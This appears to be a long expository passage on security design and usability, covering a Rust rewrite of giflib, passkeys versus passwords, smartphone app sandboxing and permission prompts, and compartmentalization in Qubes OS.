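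Google's translation of giflib into Rust shows what a careful conversion involves. The library decodes GIF images and has about 3,000 lines of C. The fullest account is a Taiwanese news report, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026). Google's Gemini model wrote the first version, and engineers corrected its handling of ownership and its connections to other C code. They then decoded more than 30 million real GIF files with both versions to confirm that the images were identical, and ran 200 million fuzzing tests over six days. The tests exposed a flaw in the original C that let it write past the end of its memory. An earlier fix had introduced the flaw, so even old code can acquire new flaws when someone edits it. Google had already switched its own systems to the Rust version when outside researchers reported the flaw.

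The new library ran as fast as the old one. Google also stopped decoding GIFs in sandboxes, which shortened the slowest responses. Isolation had been a recurring burden of using C, and the rewrite in Rust made it seem unnecessary. Without it, there is less protection if the Rust code or the compiler has a flaw. The one potential vulnerability in Android's Rust code was also in an image library, CrabbyAVIF. It would have let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory, but Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks with pages that no program may access, so the attempt would only have caused a crash.

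## Replacing passwords with passkeys instead of adding a step

Memory-safe code doesn't stop an attacker who signs in with a stolen password. For years, websites usually addressed this by also asking for a one-time code, which made every sign-in longer. Passkeys replace the password instead. The user unlocks a phone or computer with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device then proves to the website that it has the right cryptographic key. Apple, Google and Microsoft began supporting passkeys in 2022. Signing in with a passkey is quick, but most websites that offer passkeys also accept passwords, which attackers can still steal.

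### What a one-time code adds

After the password, the user enters a short code that the website sends by text message or email, or that an app on the user's phone generates. Someone who got the password from another website's breach doesn't have the code and can't get in. This protection requires the user to find the phone, wait for the message and copy the code.

Codes don't stop a fake website that relays them in real time. The victim types in the password and then the code, and the attacker's software enters both on the real website before the code expires. This works because the code is the same whichever website the victim types it into.

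### Creating a passkey and signing in

Suppose Ben wants a passkey for his Google account. He creates it once, in the first three steps, and repeats the other three whenever he signs in:

1. Ben signs in as usual and chooses to create a passkey. Google sends his browser its domain name and a challenge, which is a random number.
2. Ben's device asks for his fingerprint or PIN and generates a private and a public key for this account.
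3. The device stores the private key with the domain name and sends the public key to Google, which saves it with his account.
4. The next time Ben signs in, Google sends a new challenge. The browser looks for a passkey that matches the domain of the page he is on.
5. Ben unlocks the passkey with his fingerprint or PIN, and the device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the website's address.
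6. Google checks the signature with the public key and lets him in.

Google never receives the fingerprint or PIN, which only unlocks the private key on the device. Google doesn't have the private key either, so a thief who copied its database would get only public keys, which cannot sign anything.

*State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) gives the example of a look-alike website at g00gle.com, with zeros in place of the letter o. A user may not notice the difference, but the browser compares the names exactly and finds no passkey for g00gle.com.

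Even a signature made on the fake website would be useless at Google, as Ben's small key from the PGP example shows. Suppose the software condenses Google's challenge and the address google.com into the number 5. Ben's private key turns 5 into the signature 14, and the public key turns 14 back into 5, as Google expects. If the fake website forwarded the same challenge, the software would combine it with a different address and might get 6. The signature would then be 30, and Google would refuse the sign-in because the public key turns 30 into 6, not 5.

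Ben never has to judge whether the address is genuine. As with site isolation, the browser takes the rule from the web address, so nobody has to write a policy.

### Sign-in times and success rates

The FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, published the most widely quoted measurements in its *Passkey Index* (2025). With the research firm Liminal, it surveyed nine of its members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and TikTok, which had offered passkeys for one to three years. These companies reported that 93 percent of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 63 percent for other methods. Signing in took 8.5 seconds with a passkey and 31.2 seconds with the alternatives, which the FIDO Alliance lists as email verification, text message codes and social login (signing in through an account at another company). The figures therefore don't show how passkeys compare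 with a password that the browser fills in automatically.

Amazon says passkeys are six times faster than passwords, but it doesn't explain how it measured this. It estimates that creating a passkey takes about two minutes (Hampton, 2026, *Passkeys on Amazon Business*). If each sign-in then saves 22.7 seconds, as in the FIDO Alliance's survey, the user recovers that time by the sixth sign-in.

The success rates are less reliable than the times because people choose whether to create a passkey. Suppose frequent customers succeed 93 percent of the time with any method and occasional customers succeed 63 percent. If only the frequent customers create passkeys, a company will report the same gap as the FIDO Alliance even though passkeys have made no difference. Someone may also use a passkey at home and a code on a borrowed computer, where signing in is harder anyway. *Passkey Authentication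 Success Rate*, from Corbado, which sells passkey software, likewise counts only people who already have a passkey, so it leaves out anyone who gave up while creating one.

Some of the benefit is surely real, because opening an email and copying a code takes anyone time. To measure how much, a company could offer passkeys to a random half of its customers and compare all sign-ins in both halves, including those of people who declined the offer. Google tested site isolation in a similar way.

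Even at face value, the improvement so far is modest, because passkeys accounted for only 26 percent of sign-ins at the nine companies. If the other 74 percent succeeded at the lower rate, the overall success rate would be about 71 percent, eight points higher than without passkeys.

Independent experiments are rarer. *SSH-Passkeys* (2025) tested passkeys with SSH, a program for controlling a server from another computer. The researchers randomly assigned 40 people to use either passkeys or traditional SSH keys, which users create and install themselves. The passkey group finished the task four times faster, succeeded significantly more often, and never ran out of time. The median person using SSH keys looked for outside help more than seven times.

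Random assignment makes this a fairer test than the companies' figures, but we can learn little from it about passwords. The passkey group did not have to handle keys, which was the task most PGP users failed at. For ordinary websites, Bhardwaj and Sastry cite a 2023 study by Kunke and colleagues. Its participants found passkeys more convenient than passwords but were confused about how passkeys move between devices.

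### Losing a phone, changing brands and sharing an account

*A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) points out that a user who loses a phone also loses any passkey stored only on it. Apple, Google and other companies therefore offer credential managers, which keep encrypted copies online and put them on the user's other devices. A person who buys a new phone of the same brand can get the passkeys back by signing in to the manufacturer's account. This takes the user little effort, but they now depend on that one account and can lose access to many websites if they are locked out of it.

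Someone without a copy or a second passkey has to recover each account separately, perhaps through an emailed link or a call to customer support. Google's team has acknowledged that passkeys do not fully solve account creation and recovery, according to *FIDO Authenticate 2025*, a conference report from the security company OneSpan.

At work, administrators handle much of the passkey recovery. In the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,400 people who help decide how employees sign in, 89 percent were confident that their organization could restore access after an employee lost a passkey. About half of the confident respondents relied on a recovery process run by administrators, and 41 percent had employees register more than one device or credential. These answers don't show how many employees regained access or how long it took.

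Switching to another manufacturer's phone is harder than replacing a phone with one of the same brand, because the old manufacturer holds the copies of the passkeys. For an occasional sign-in on another brand's device, the user can scan a QR code on the website with the phone that has the passkey, and the phone completes the sign-in over Bluetooth. This works between an iPhone and a Windows laptop, but the user once again has to find the phone.

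A permanent move requires either creating a new passkey on each website or transferring the old ones. In iOS 26, Apple added a way to transfer passkeys between its password manager and others, according to AllMind's *Apple @ Work*. Among the organizations in the FIDO Alliance's survey that reported technical or recovery barriers, 39 percent worried that employees could export synced passkeys. Making transfers easier for users may make it harder for administrators to know where the company's passkeys are.

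The same share, 39 percent, reported difficulties with shared devices, such as a terminal that several shop workers use in turn. Unlocking a passkey with a fingerprint suits a device with one owner. Sharing an account at home is also harder, because a couple can tell each other the password to a streaming account but can't read out a private key. Each person needs a separate passkey, if the website allows that, or a credential manager that can share one. Some people will find it easier to keep using the password.

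### Why a remaining password limits the protection

Bhardwaj and Sastry found that major services mostly offer passkeys alongside passwords. Suppose Ben has a passkey but his password still works. An attacker's fake website can display a message that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and prompt him for his password. If he types it, the attacker can sign in to the real website without breaking the passkey.

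The table shows which attacks succeed against four kinds of account. In the last column, the website has removed the password and has no weaker way to recover the account. A session cookie is a small file that keeps a browser signed in, and malicious software on the user's computer can copy it.

| Attack | Password | Password and code | Passkey, password still works | Passkey only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
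| Trying a password stolen from another website | Succeeds if the user reused it | Fails | Succeeds if the user reused it | Fails |
| Fake website that forwards what the victim types | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds if the victim types the password | Fails |
| Stealing the session cookie after sign-in | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

An account that accepts either a passkey or a password alone is easier to break into with a reused password than one that always requires a password and a code. Websites can avoid this by asking for a code whenever someone signs in with the password. The account is then about as secure as it was before the owner added a passkey, but more convenient, because the owner can usually sign in with the passkey and skip the code.

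A remaining password does less harm if its owner never needs it. Ben could replace his with a long random one, and after a year of using only his fingerprint, he might be suspicious of a password prompt. It is unclear how many people would be. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 32 percent of the 945 organizations that had begun introducing passkeys reported fewer phishing incidents. But the respondents were judging their own projects, and the survey had no comparison group.

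Websites keep passwords partly because users can lose their passkeys. If a website deletes Ben's password and he then loses his only passkey, the website needs another way to recognize him. An emailed link would let in anyone who controls his email account. Checking an identity document would be safer but would take Ben's time and cost the website money. Removing the password therefore helps only if the recovery method is harder to abuse than the password was.

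### Adoption in 2026

By May 2026 people were using five billion passkeys, according to the FIDO Alliance. In its survey of 11,000 people in ten countries, 75 percent had created a passkey for at least some accounts, and 49 percent said they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time. Amazon announced in October that more than 500 million of its customers had a passkey. According to Thurrott's *456 Million Amazon Customers Have Enrolled in Passkeys*, Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, suggested that customers had adopted them because signing in was so much easier, not necessarily for the security.

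Sign-in records show less passkey use than the survey answers suggest. The password manager company Dashlane analyzed its own users' sign-ins between July 2025 and June 2026 and found that passkeys accounted for 28 percent at Google, 18 percent at PayPal, 17 percent at Amazon and 8 percent at eBay (Muncaster, 2026, *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*). Dashlane already fills in its users' passwords, so they save less time than most people would by switching to passkeys. Still, the figure for Google is close to the 26 percent that the FIDO Alliance's nine companies reported for all their customers.

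Someone who uses passkeys whenever possible may still type passwords most of the time, because most websites don't offer an alternative. Bhardwaj and Sastry ran an automated browser over the 100,000 most popular websites and found passkey support on 11.3 percent of those it scanned. The share was 20 percent among the top 100 and 6.9 percent in the lower half of the list. Their count includes websites that built no passkey support themselves but only let people sign in through a company such as Google, where the user may have a passkey. But it misses websites that mention passkeys only after the user has signed in. The list dates from March 2025, so support has probably grown since.

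Workplaces have also been slow to give up passwords. In the FIDO Alliance's survey of organizations, 57 percent said their employees mostly signed in with a password, with or without a code, and 30 percent said their employees mostly used passkeys. Knowing about passkeys is evidently not enough to make people switch. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by Yubico and Okta, two companies that sell sign-in products, in which 87 percent of security professionals knew about passkeys but 43 percent still used passwords at work.

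Defaults have made more difference. Google made passkeys the default for personal accounts in 2023, according to *Passkey use doubles year over year, Google, Amazon lead in authentications* (SC Media, 2025), and 9to5Mac credits that decision with raising passkey use at Google by more than 350 percent. *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the British government began offering passkeys to the more than 23 million users of One Login, its shared account for public services.

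Passkeys are among the measures whose inconvenience is still disappearing. Signing in with one on a user's own phone already takes less effort than before and resists phishing better, a combination that one-time codes never offered. But users still have passwords on most websites, and recovering an account or switching phone brands can take more work than it did with a password alone. HTTPS went through a similar stage before nearly all public websites supported it.

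Few companies have tried to end that stage for passkeys. LY Corporation, which runs Yahoo Japan, has given its users until spring 2027 to switch. How many people it locks out, and how it lets them back in, will be better evidence of the remaining inconvenience than another count of passkeys created.

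## Fixing the boundary before the apps exist, as smartphones did

Websites that introduce passkeys still have to support people who use passwords, whereas Android and iOS began confining each app to its own files when there were hardly any existing apps to support. This separation now protects billions of phones, and their owners rarely notice it except when a prompt asks whether an app may use something outside its own area, such as the camera or the contact list. People answer these prompts with some care but often don't know how much access they are granting.

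### When one app tries to read another's files

Desktop systems such as Windows, macOS and Linux were designed to keep people's accounts apart, and a program that a user starts can do whatever that user's account can do. Android uses the same mechanism to keep apps apart, giving each app a user ID as if the app were a person with an account. *Google Android* (2009), a review of the system's security, described this design about a year after the first Android phone went on sale.

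Suppose Ana has a mail app and installs a flashlight app that is secretly malicious:

1. Android has given the mail app the user ID 10062 and gives the flashlight app 10075. Each app has a private directory that belongs to its user ID.
2. The flashlight app requests the file that contains Ana's mail.
3. The kernel, the core of the operating system, compares the IDs. The directory belongs to 10062, but the request comes from 10075.
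4. The kernel refuses, and the flashlight app receives an error. Ana sees nothing and has nothing to decide.

The kernel enforces the rule, so it applies to apps in any programming language, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*. Developers could originally make an app's files readable by every other app, which led to leaks. Android 9 added a second set of rules that prevents apps written for that version or later from sharing files this way.

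On an iPhone, all apps from outside developers run as the same user, "mobile", so comparing user IDs cannot tell them apart. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, the system instead restricts each app to its own home directory, whose location is randomly assigned. An app can get other information only through services that the system provides.

On a traditional desktop, the mail program and the flashlight program both run under Ana's user ID, so the kernel lets either one open her files. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) points out that ransomware, which encrypts people's files and demands payment, doesn't break the rules of such a system if it rewrites only files that the user could rewrite.

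Phone makers could change this arrangement because they were starting new platforms. *Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda) describes phone permission systems as an opportunity the new platforms provided, and notes that similar efforts on desktops imposed requirements on applications. Phone programmers had to learn the rules too, but they were learning a new system anyway, and the boundary didn't break anything they had already written. Chrome's engineers, by contrast, had to isolate websites without breaking the existing web.

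### Permission lists that few people read

Many apps need access to something outside their own directory, so somebody has to decide what to allow. Android originally left this to the user, who saw a list of every permission the app requested and could either accept them all or cancel the installation. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions.

Adrienne Porter Felt, who later led the study of HTTPS adoption, tested whether people used these lists. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online, and 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. Four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who didn't look said they used to. About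 90 percent of apps displayed such warnings, so prompt fatigue is a likely reason they stopped.

People who read the list could still misunderstand it. Only eight of 302 people, or 3 percent, correctly answered three multiple-choice questions about permissions. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one. About 21 percent of answers met that standard, while 53 percent included at least one correct choice. Some mistakes came from Android's wording. It listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought the permission let an app charge their credit card as knew that it let the app make calls.

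A minority did benefit, as five of the 25 people interviewed could describe canceling an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people could protect others by writing reviews, which most participants did read.

### Prompts at the moment of use

iOS began asking for permission while people were using an app in 2012, and Android followed in 2015. A question about the microphone now appears when someone tries to record a message, for example, and the user can refuse without giving up the app.

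*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded the choices of 1,719 Android users in ten countries and regions for 30 days. Participants made 36,152 permission decisions, or about 21 each, roughly two every three days. They refused 16.7 percent of requests overall, so they evidently weren't approving everything automatically. The refusal rate was 26.9 percent for requests they said they hadn't expected and 12.2 percent for those they had. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), participants were comfortable with 90 percent of the permissions they granted, so about one in ten may have been granted reluctantly.

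Explanations from the app seemed to make people more willing to grant requests. People refused 7.1 percent of requests with an explanation and 15.4 percent of those without. But some apps show the explanation in their own window first and trigger the system's prompt only if the user agrees there. Cao and colleagues identified 540 refusals in such windows and left them out of these rates. Adding them to the roughly 1,800 explained requests would raise the refusal rate for explained requests to about 28 percent. This figure is rough because some of the 540 may be repeats or may have come from web pages, but it is high enough to put the benefit of explanations in doubt.

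Even people who answer permission prompts thoughtfully can grant more than they realize. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (2021), Shen, Wei and colleagues found that only 6.1 percent of survey respondents could tell from the prompts what each group of permissions allowed. For example, accepting a prompt about making and managing phone calls also gave the app the phone's unique ID. Android groups permissions so that people see fewer prompts, but each prompt then covers more than it describes. An app that has one permission in a group may also get others without a new prompt, which *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) calls "silent consent."

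Google has taken some of these decisions away from users. Android grants low-risk permissions automatically. Apps can't show a prompt for the riskiest permissions they can get, so the user has to find the setting and turn it on. Since Android 11, the system also withdraws permissions from unused apps. That seems to match what people want. In *I do (not) need that Feature!* (2024), Prange, Knierim and colleagues followed 132 Android users for two weeks and found that most withdrawn permissions belonged to rarely used apps or weren't essential to the app. But Android itself may have made some of those withdrawals. Many decisions remain with users, and *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) still describes users as a weak link.

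### Choosing a photo as permission to read it

Permission prompts, like approval prompts in AI agents, often interrupt people to ask about something they have just requested. In *Aligning Security and Usability* (2004), Yee proposed treating the request itself as permission. When Ana attaches a file to an email, she also gives the recipient permission to read it, and she wouldn't want to be asked about that separately. Yee called this security by designation and contrasted it with security by admonition, in which the computer warns or asks.

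Yee applied the idea to the window where people choose a file to open. On desktops of the time, the program received the file's name and then opened the file using its access to the whole disk. Yee suggested that the operating system display the window and give the program access only to the chosen file, with no change to what the user clicks.

Phones now do this with photos. Suppose Ana has 4,000 photos, including one of her passport, and wants to send a picture of her cat through a new chat app. If the app requests access to her photo library, she taps the attachment button, allows it and chooses the picture. The app can then read every photo, including ones she takes later, until she withdraws the permission. With a system picker, she taps the attachment button and the operating system displays her photos in a window that the app cannot read. She taps the cat picture, and the app receives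 only that picture.

| | Access to the library | System picker |
|---|---|---|
| Taps to choose the first photo | 3 | 2 |
| Taps to choose each later photo | 2 | 2 |
| Photos the app can read after she sends one | 4,000 | 1 |
| Photos the app can read after she sends 50 | 4,000 and any new ones | 50 |
| Work to back up all 4,000 | One permission | Choosing all of them, then every new one |

The picker requires less effort and exposes far less, unless the app needs everything. It also can't control what the app does with the cat picture afterward.

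*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended this approach to the camera, location, clipboard and other resources. In its design, apps include buttons that the operating system draws. Tapping the camera button takes a picture and gives the app permission for that one picture. To make sure that the tap is real and that the user saw the button, the system prevents apps from covering or pressing it, and the button works only after it has been fully visible in one place for 200 milliseconds. A dishonest game could still trick people, for instance by using location buttons as the circles in tic-tac-toe.

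To see how often this would be enough, the researchers examined 100 popular Android apps and found 143 uses of such resources. In 62 percent of these uses, the app needed access only once or for one session, in direct response to something the user did. Only five apps needed permanent access, for example to process incoming text messages. That number may be higher, because the researchers were evaluating their own design and couldn't establish the purpose of 14 percent of the uses. App programmers would have had little to do. Adding the picker to Microsoft Word took about 15 lines of code, although the system's side took 285.

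Pickers have become more common than the special buttons. Mayrhofer and colleagues list preferring pickers to broad permissions as one of Android's principles, and since 2025 Google Play has let apps access the whole photo library only if their main purpose requires it. Phones still rely mostly on prompts for the camera, microphone and location.

### What phone users gave up

Mayrhofer and colleagues acknowledge that Android's model seems at first glance to give users less power than a traditional desktop, where Ana could write a short script that copies figures from her mail into a spreadsheet every night. An ordinary phone app can't read either program's private files, so the developers of both have to support the transfer, usually through a share menu where Ana selects each item herself.

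Accessibility services, meant for people with disabilities, can get around this because they can read and operate other apps' screens. Cao and colleagues needed participants to turn one on so that their research app could record answers to permission prompts. Malicious apps used the same access, so Google restricted it.

Backup is harder for similar reasons. An independent backup app can copy the photos it has permission to read but not other apps' private files, so a complete backup depends on the company that makes the operating system. Mayrhofer and colleagues treat device backup as an exception to their general rule that the user, the developer and the platform must all consent to an action.

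Many iPhone owners have also lost the freedom to install what they like. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* explains that outside the European Union, apps must come from the App Store, where Apple reviews them. Isolation doesn't require this restriction, since Android separates apps just as firmly and lets people install them from other sources.

These losses are hard to measure. Researchers can count prompts and refusals, but not the automation and backup tools that nobody wrote because the boundary would have blocked them. Setting the boundary before the apps existed spared developers the work of fixing old programs, and few people lost a program they already liked.

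### Boundaries that arrived after the software

Android's early boundary had a large gap. Photos, downloads and documents were in shared storage, and Felt and colleagues found that any app could view or change the photo library without permission. Google began to close the gap in 2019 with Android 10, which stopped apps from directly opening shared folders such as the camera folder.

By then many apps relied on those folders. Apps written for earlier versions therefore kept their old access by default, and developers updating an app for Android 10 could temporarily opt out of the change. Android 11 ended the opt-out for apps written for that version and added an "all files access" setting for programs such as file managers and backup tools. Google decides which apps on Google Play may request it. In May 2025 Nextcloud, which makes software for storing files on one's own server, complained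 that its Android app had lost this access and could now upload only photos and videos. Google agreed within days to restore the access.

The private directories that Android had from the start needed no such exemptions or reviews. Comparing them with Android's shared storage gives better evidence that timing matters than comparing phones with desktops, which differ in many other ways. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people expect several apps to use the same photos but few expect a flashlight app to open their mail, so shared storage would have needed a more complicated policy even in 2008.

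The switch to prompts at the moment of use also came late for Android. Android 6 and several later versions still gave older apps all their permissions at installation so that those apps would keep working. In 2018, three years after the switch, Shen and colleagues found at least one such app on 61.8 percent of 4,636 phones. The owners had all installed an app for checking permissions, so they were probably more careful than most users. Google Play eventually required new apps and updates to be written for a recent version of Android.

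Apple had less control over Mac software, which people had been buying from many sources for decades. In June 2012, after postponing the deadline, Apple began requiring apps in its Mac App Store to run in a sandbox. A sandboxed app can open a file that the user chooses in the system's file-selection window, much as Yee had proposed. This suits a program that edits one document at a time, but a website editor may need hundreds of related files and several outside tools. Because of difficulties with the sandbox, the software company Panic released a new version of its website editor, Coda, only outside the store in 2014. Apple doesn't require the sandbox for programs sold elsewhere, so Panic's customers still had an editor that worked, but it lacked the sandbox's protection.

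Apple later added protection for the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders that also covers programs outside the sandbox. These programs can keep running with few changes, but users have to answer more prompts. Yee warned in 2004 that security added to a finished product often consists of extra settings and prompts. Another option is to run existing desktop programs unchanged in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems, but users have to decide which programs and files belong in each.

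## Leaving the separation to users, as Qubes OS does

Qubes OS is a free desktop operating system that divides a person's computing into separate virtual machines for different purposes or levels of trust, so that a malicious email attachment can't reach the same person's bank account. Dividing computing into isolated parts this way is called compartmentalization. It leaves almost no work to programmers and most of it to users, who have to sort their tasks into the parts and decide what may pass between them. More than a decade after its first release, Qubes has tens of thousands of users, while popular versions of Linux have millions.

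### How Qubes divides a computer

Qubes OS calls each virtual machine a qube. A program called Xen divides the computer's memory and processor time among the qubes and keeps them apart. As Brockmeier explained in *A modest update to Qubes OS* (2024), a new installation offers three qubes for everyday use, named "work", "personal" and "untrusted", each with its own browser and file manager. Users can add as many as they like. Other qubes handle the network and USB devices, so an attacker who breaks in through the Wi-Fi software doesn't immediately reach the user's files. An administrative qube called dom0 controls the rest.

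Everyday qubes keep the user's files but get their programs from a template, a master copy of Linux that several qubes can share. One update to the template serves all of them. When a qube restarts, it loses any changes an attacker made to its programs, along with any programs the user installed there instead of in the template. For risky tasks, users can open disposables, temporary qubes that the system deletes after use.

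All the windows appear on one desktop. Dom0 draws a colored border around each, for example red for "untrusted" and blue for "work". A hostile program in the untrusted qube can imitate a bank's login page, but it can't change the red border. Users still have to notice the color and remember what it means.

Nothing moves between qubes unless the user moves it or has set a rule that allows it. Copying text takes four keyboard shortcuts instead of two. The user copies the text within one qube, copies it to a shared clipboard, transfers it to the other qube's clipboard, and pastes it into the document. To copy a file, the user chooses the destination in a window that dom0 displays.

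### Opening and filing one attachment

The official Qubes OS guide to organizing qubes follows three fictional users, whom the project based on interviews and questionnaires. One is Bob, an investigative journalist with little technical knowledge, who often receives files from strangers. A colleague set up his laptop with separate qubes for public email, email with colleagues, and writing. He also has several vaults, which are qubes with no network access, usually one for each story. When a tip arrives with a document attached, he proceeds roughly as follows:

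1. Bob clicks the attachment in the public email qube. His mail program opens it in a disposable with no network access. If the document is malicious, it can take over only the disposable and can't send anything out.
2. He reads the document, closes it and decides whether to keep it.
3. He decides which vault it belongs in. If the tip starts a new story, he creates a new vault.
4. He saves the attachment, gives the command to copy it to another qube and selects the vault.
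5. Later he wants to quote a paragraph. His colleague has told him never to copy text or files from a less trusted qube to a more trusted one, so he has to decide whether the vault is less trusted than the writing qube. If it is, he retypes the paragraph.

| Stage | Decision on an ordinary laptop | Decision on Qubes |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the document | Is it safe? | None |
| After reading it | Is it worth keeping? | Is it worth keeping? |
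| Filing it | Which folder? | Which vault, or a new one? |
| Quoting it | None | May this text enter the writing qube? |

Bob makes three decisions on either computer. With Qubes, he no longer has to decide whether a stranger's document is safe to open, which is the decision he is least able to make. Instead, he has to judge how much he trusts his own compartments. The consequences of misfiling also differ, since a document in the wrong folder is hard to find, while a malicious document in the wrong Qubes vault may expose another story's sources.

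This count leaves out the decisions Bob's colleague made beforehand, such as having two email qubes and opening attachments offline. Without the colleague, Bob would have had to make those decisions too.

### Sorting a life into compartments

In *Partitioning my digital life into security domains* (2011), Qubes OS founder Joanna Rutkowska described dividing her own computer use into 13 compartments, including separate ones for banking, shopping, accounting, her blog and private messages to her partner. She acknowledged that most users would want something simpler.

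Rutkowska could list her compartments easily, but she found it harder to manage movement between them. With *n* compartments there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible directions for copying, or 6 for the three default qubes and 156 for her 13. She regularly used only a few, mostly from more trusted compartments to less trusted ones, as when she opened a link from a work email in her untrusted browser. She worried about copying in the other direction. To send a colleague the address of an interesting page, for example, she had to paste text from her least trusted compartment into her work email without being certain what she was pasting.

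Software can't easily decide what to separate because the right boundary depends on facts about the user's life. Chrome separates websites by address and phones separate apps by identity, but someone may use the same browser and email service for two jobs that have to stay apart. Rutkowska booked business hotels and bought groceries in one compartment because she paid for both with the same card, and she would have used two if she'd had a company card. Carol, the investor in the official guide, has a separate qube for each bank but only one for all her credit cards, partly because the law protects her better against card fraud.

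Users who separate their own work can also choose to separate less of it. Alice, the software developer in the guide, likes to keep each client's code in its own qubes. Running many qubes at once takes up memory and becomes a nuisance, so she sometimes builds and tests several projects in one. The program of the 2026 Qubes OS Summit mentions that people who test radio equipment may also be tempted to put all their tools in "one bloated qube."

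Merging may be sensible, given Herley's arithmetic about user effort. But a malicious component that Alice downloads for one project can now tamper with another client's software. Her computer still has the same colored borders and looks as secure as before.

### Counting users and asking them

According to Qubes OS's *Statistics*, the project estimates its number of users by counting the different internet addresses that contact its update servers each month. Many users connect through Tor, a network that hides their addresses, so the project estimates their number by assuming that they make as many requests per person as everyone else. If 40,000 ordinary addresses sent 400,000 requests and Tor sent another 50,000, the estimate would be 45,000 users. The estimate can be too high because a laptop that connects from home and from a café counts twice, or too low because ten laptops in one office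 may count once. The method can distinguish tens of thousands of users from millions, but it is too rough for small monthly changes to mean much.

In 2020 the Qubes OS project also published the results of a survey that more than 2,100 people had chosen to answer. About 60 percent worked in IT, and 54 percent had Qubes installed. Many respondents gave hardware compatibility as a reason for not using Qubes or for giving it up, although the project didn't publish a percentage. About 38 percent typically ran three to five qubes at once, and a similar share ran six to ten.

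In the Qubes project's survey, 48 percent of respondents chose Linux as the operating system they found most comfortable, and about 21 percent chose Qubes. Even if everyone who chose Qubes had it installed, they would make up only 39 percent of the respondents who did, so most of those running Qubes found another system more comfortable, even though they were interested enough to answer the survey.

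The survey is weaker evidence about why people don't use Qubes. Someone whose laptop can't run it may keep following the project and hope for a fix, while someone who got tired of sorting files has little reason to answer the survey, so hardware problems could seem more important than they are. The survey also leaves out people who had never heard of Qubes. The project closed a new survey on July 13, 2026 (Qubes OS's *Last chance to take the 2026 user survey! (10-20 minutes)* (2026)), and its results may show whether hardware is still such a common complaint.

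### Which obstacles engineering could remove

Hardware compatibility depends mostly on money and staff. The Qubes project told its survey respondents that it had too few people to test all the combinations of computer parts and fix the bugs. Buyers can avoid the problem by choosing a model the project has certified, but that doesn't help someone who wants to try Qubes on a laptop they already own.

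The newest release, Qubes 4.3.2 from October 2, 2026, requires at least 6 GB of memory, and the project recommends 16 GB, according to OpenNET's *Обновление ОС Qubes 4.3.2, использующей виртуализацию для изоляции приложений* (2026). Each qube runs its own operating system, so it needs far more memory than one of Chrome's extra processes. If a qube takes 1 GB, eight open qubes need 8 GB. Developers have reduced memory use by choosing a lighter desktop for the templates, and users can buy more memory.

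Graphics are a harder problem. Qubes normally has the main processor draw each program's windows, because sharing the graphics chip would give a hostile qube more code to attack. This makes video and games slow. A user in the forum discussion *What is the status of iGPU support for Qubes?* complained that a separate graphics card would cost thousands more and still serve only one qube at a time. In *What Is the Current State of Qubes OS GPU Support?*, another user had assigned a card to a qube and was happy running games and AI models in it. The October 2026 summit included a talk called "VirtIO-GPU is coming to Qubes OS", about a kind of virtual graphics card that lets several machines share a real one. Better graphics seem achievable, though the shared code will need careful protection.

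Developers are also shortening the wait. Qubes 4.3, released last December, can start disposables before anyone needs them (Qubes OS, 2025). Chrome's spare renderer works the same way, and both use more memory to save time.

Maintenance still takes effort. Support for Qubes 4.2 ended on June 21, 2026, six months after its successor came out, so users had to upgrade. Qubes OS (2026) advised them to make a full backup first and warned that people who restored older templates might have to enter two commands in a terminal. Qubes now checks for updates in the background and offers to restart the affected qubes. An experimental system called Spectrum, largely inspired by Qubes, is meant to spare users such maintenance altogether, according to *Qubes OS Summit 2025 in Berlin* (2025), a report by 3mdeb, a firmware company that helps organize the summit.

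Some problems that seem technical also involve policy. People at the 2025 summit complained that they kept forgetting to switch their microphone and headset between qubes before video calls. Qubes 4.3 lets users assign a device permanently to one qube, which solves the problem if all their calls are in that qube. It doesn't help someone who makes work and private calls in separate qubes, because the computer can't determine which one should have the microphone.

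Users would still have to decide which compartment each file and task belongs in, even if engineers made Qubes run on more computers, with faster graphics and less maintenance. Ready-made compartments for particular occupations could spare most users the initial sorting, but users would still have to handle unusual cases, such as a document that belongs to two projects.

Making it easier to move things between qubes can also introduce new flaws. Qubes OS's *QSB-118* (August 2026) announced a fix for the tool that copies files out of dom0. A malicious receiving qube could use the tool's error reports to run commands in dom0 and so take control of the whole computer.

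### An everyday system or a specialist's tool

The developers argue that Qubes can serve as an everyday system. In their guide, Alice uses one computer for her clients and her private life, and Bob does all his daily work without typing a command. Bob is the better example because he isn't an expert, but he does the same few tasks every day, never tries new software and had a colleague set everything up. The guide shows that Qubes can suit a nontechnical person with a steady routine and some help, but it doesn't show that Qubes would suit most people.

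A company can provide that help. At the 2025 summit, Matthias Ferdinand described using Qubes for the workstations of his company's IT administrators. According to 3mdeb, both the company's procedures and the way people used Qubes had to change.

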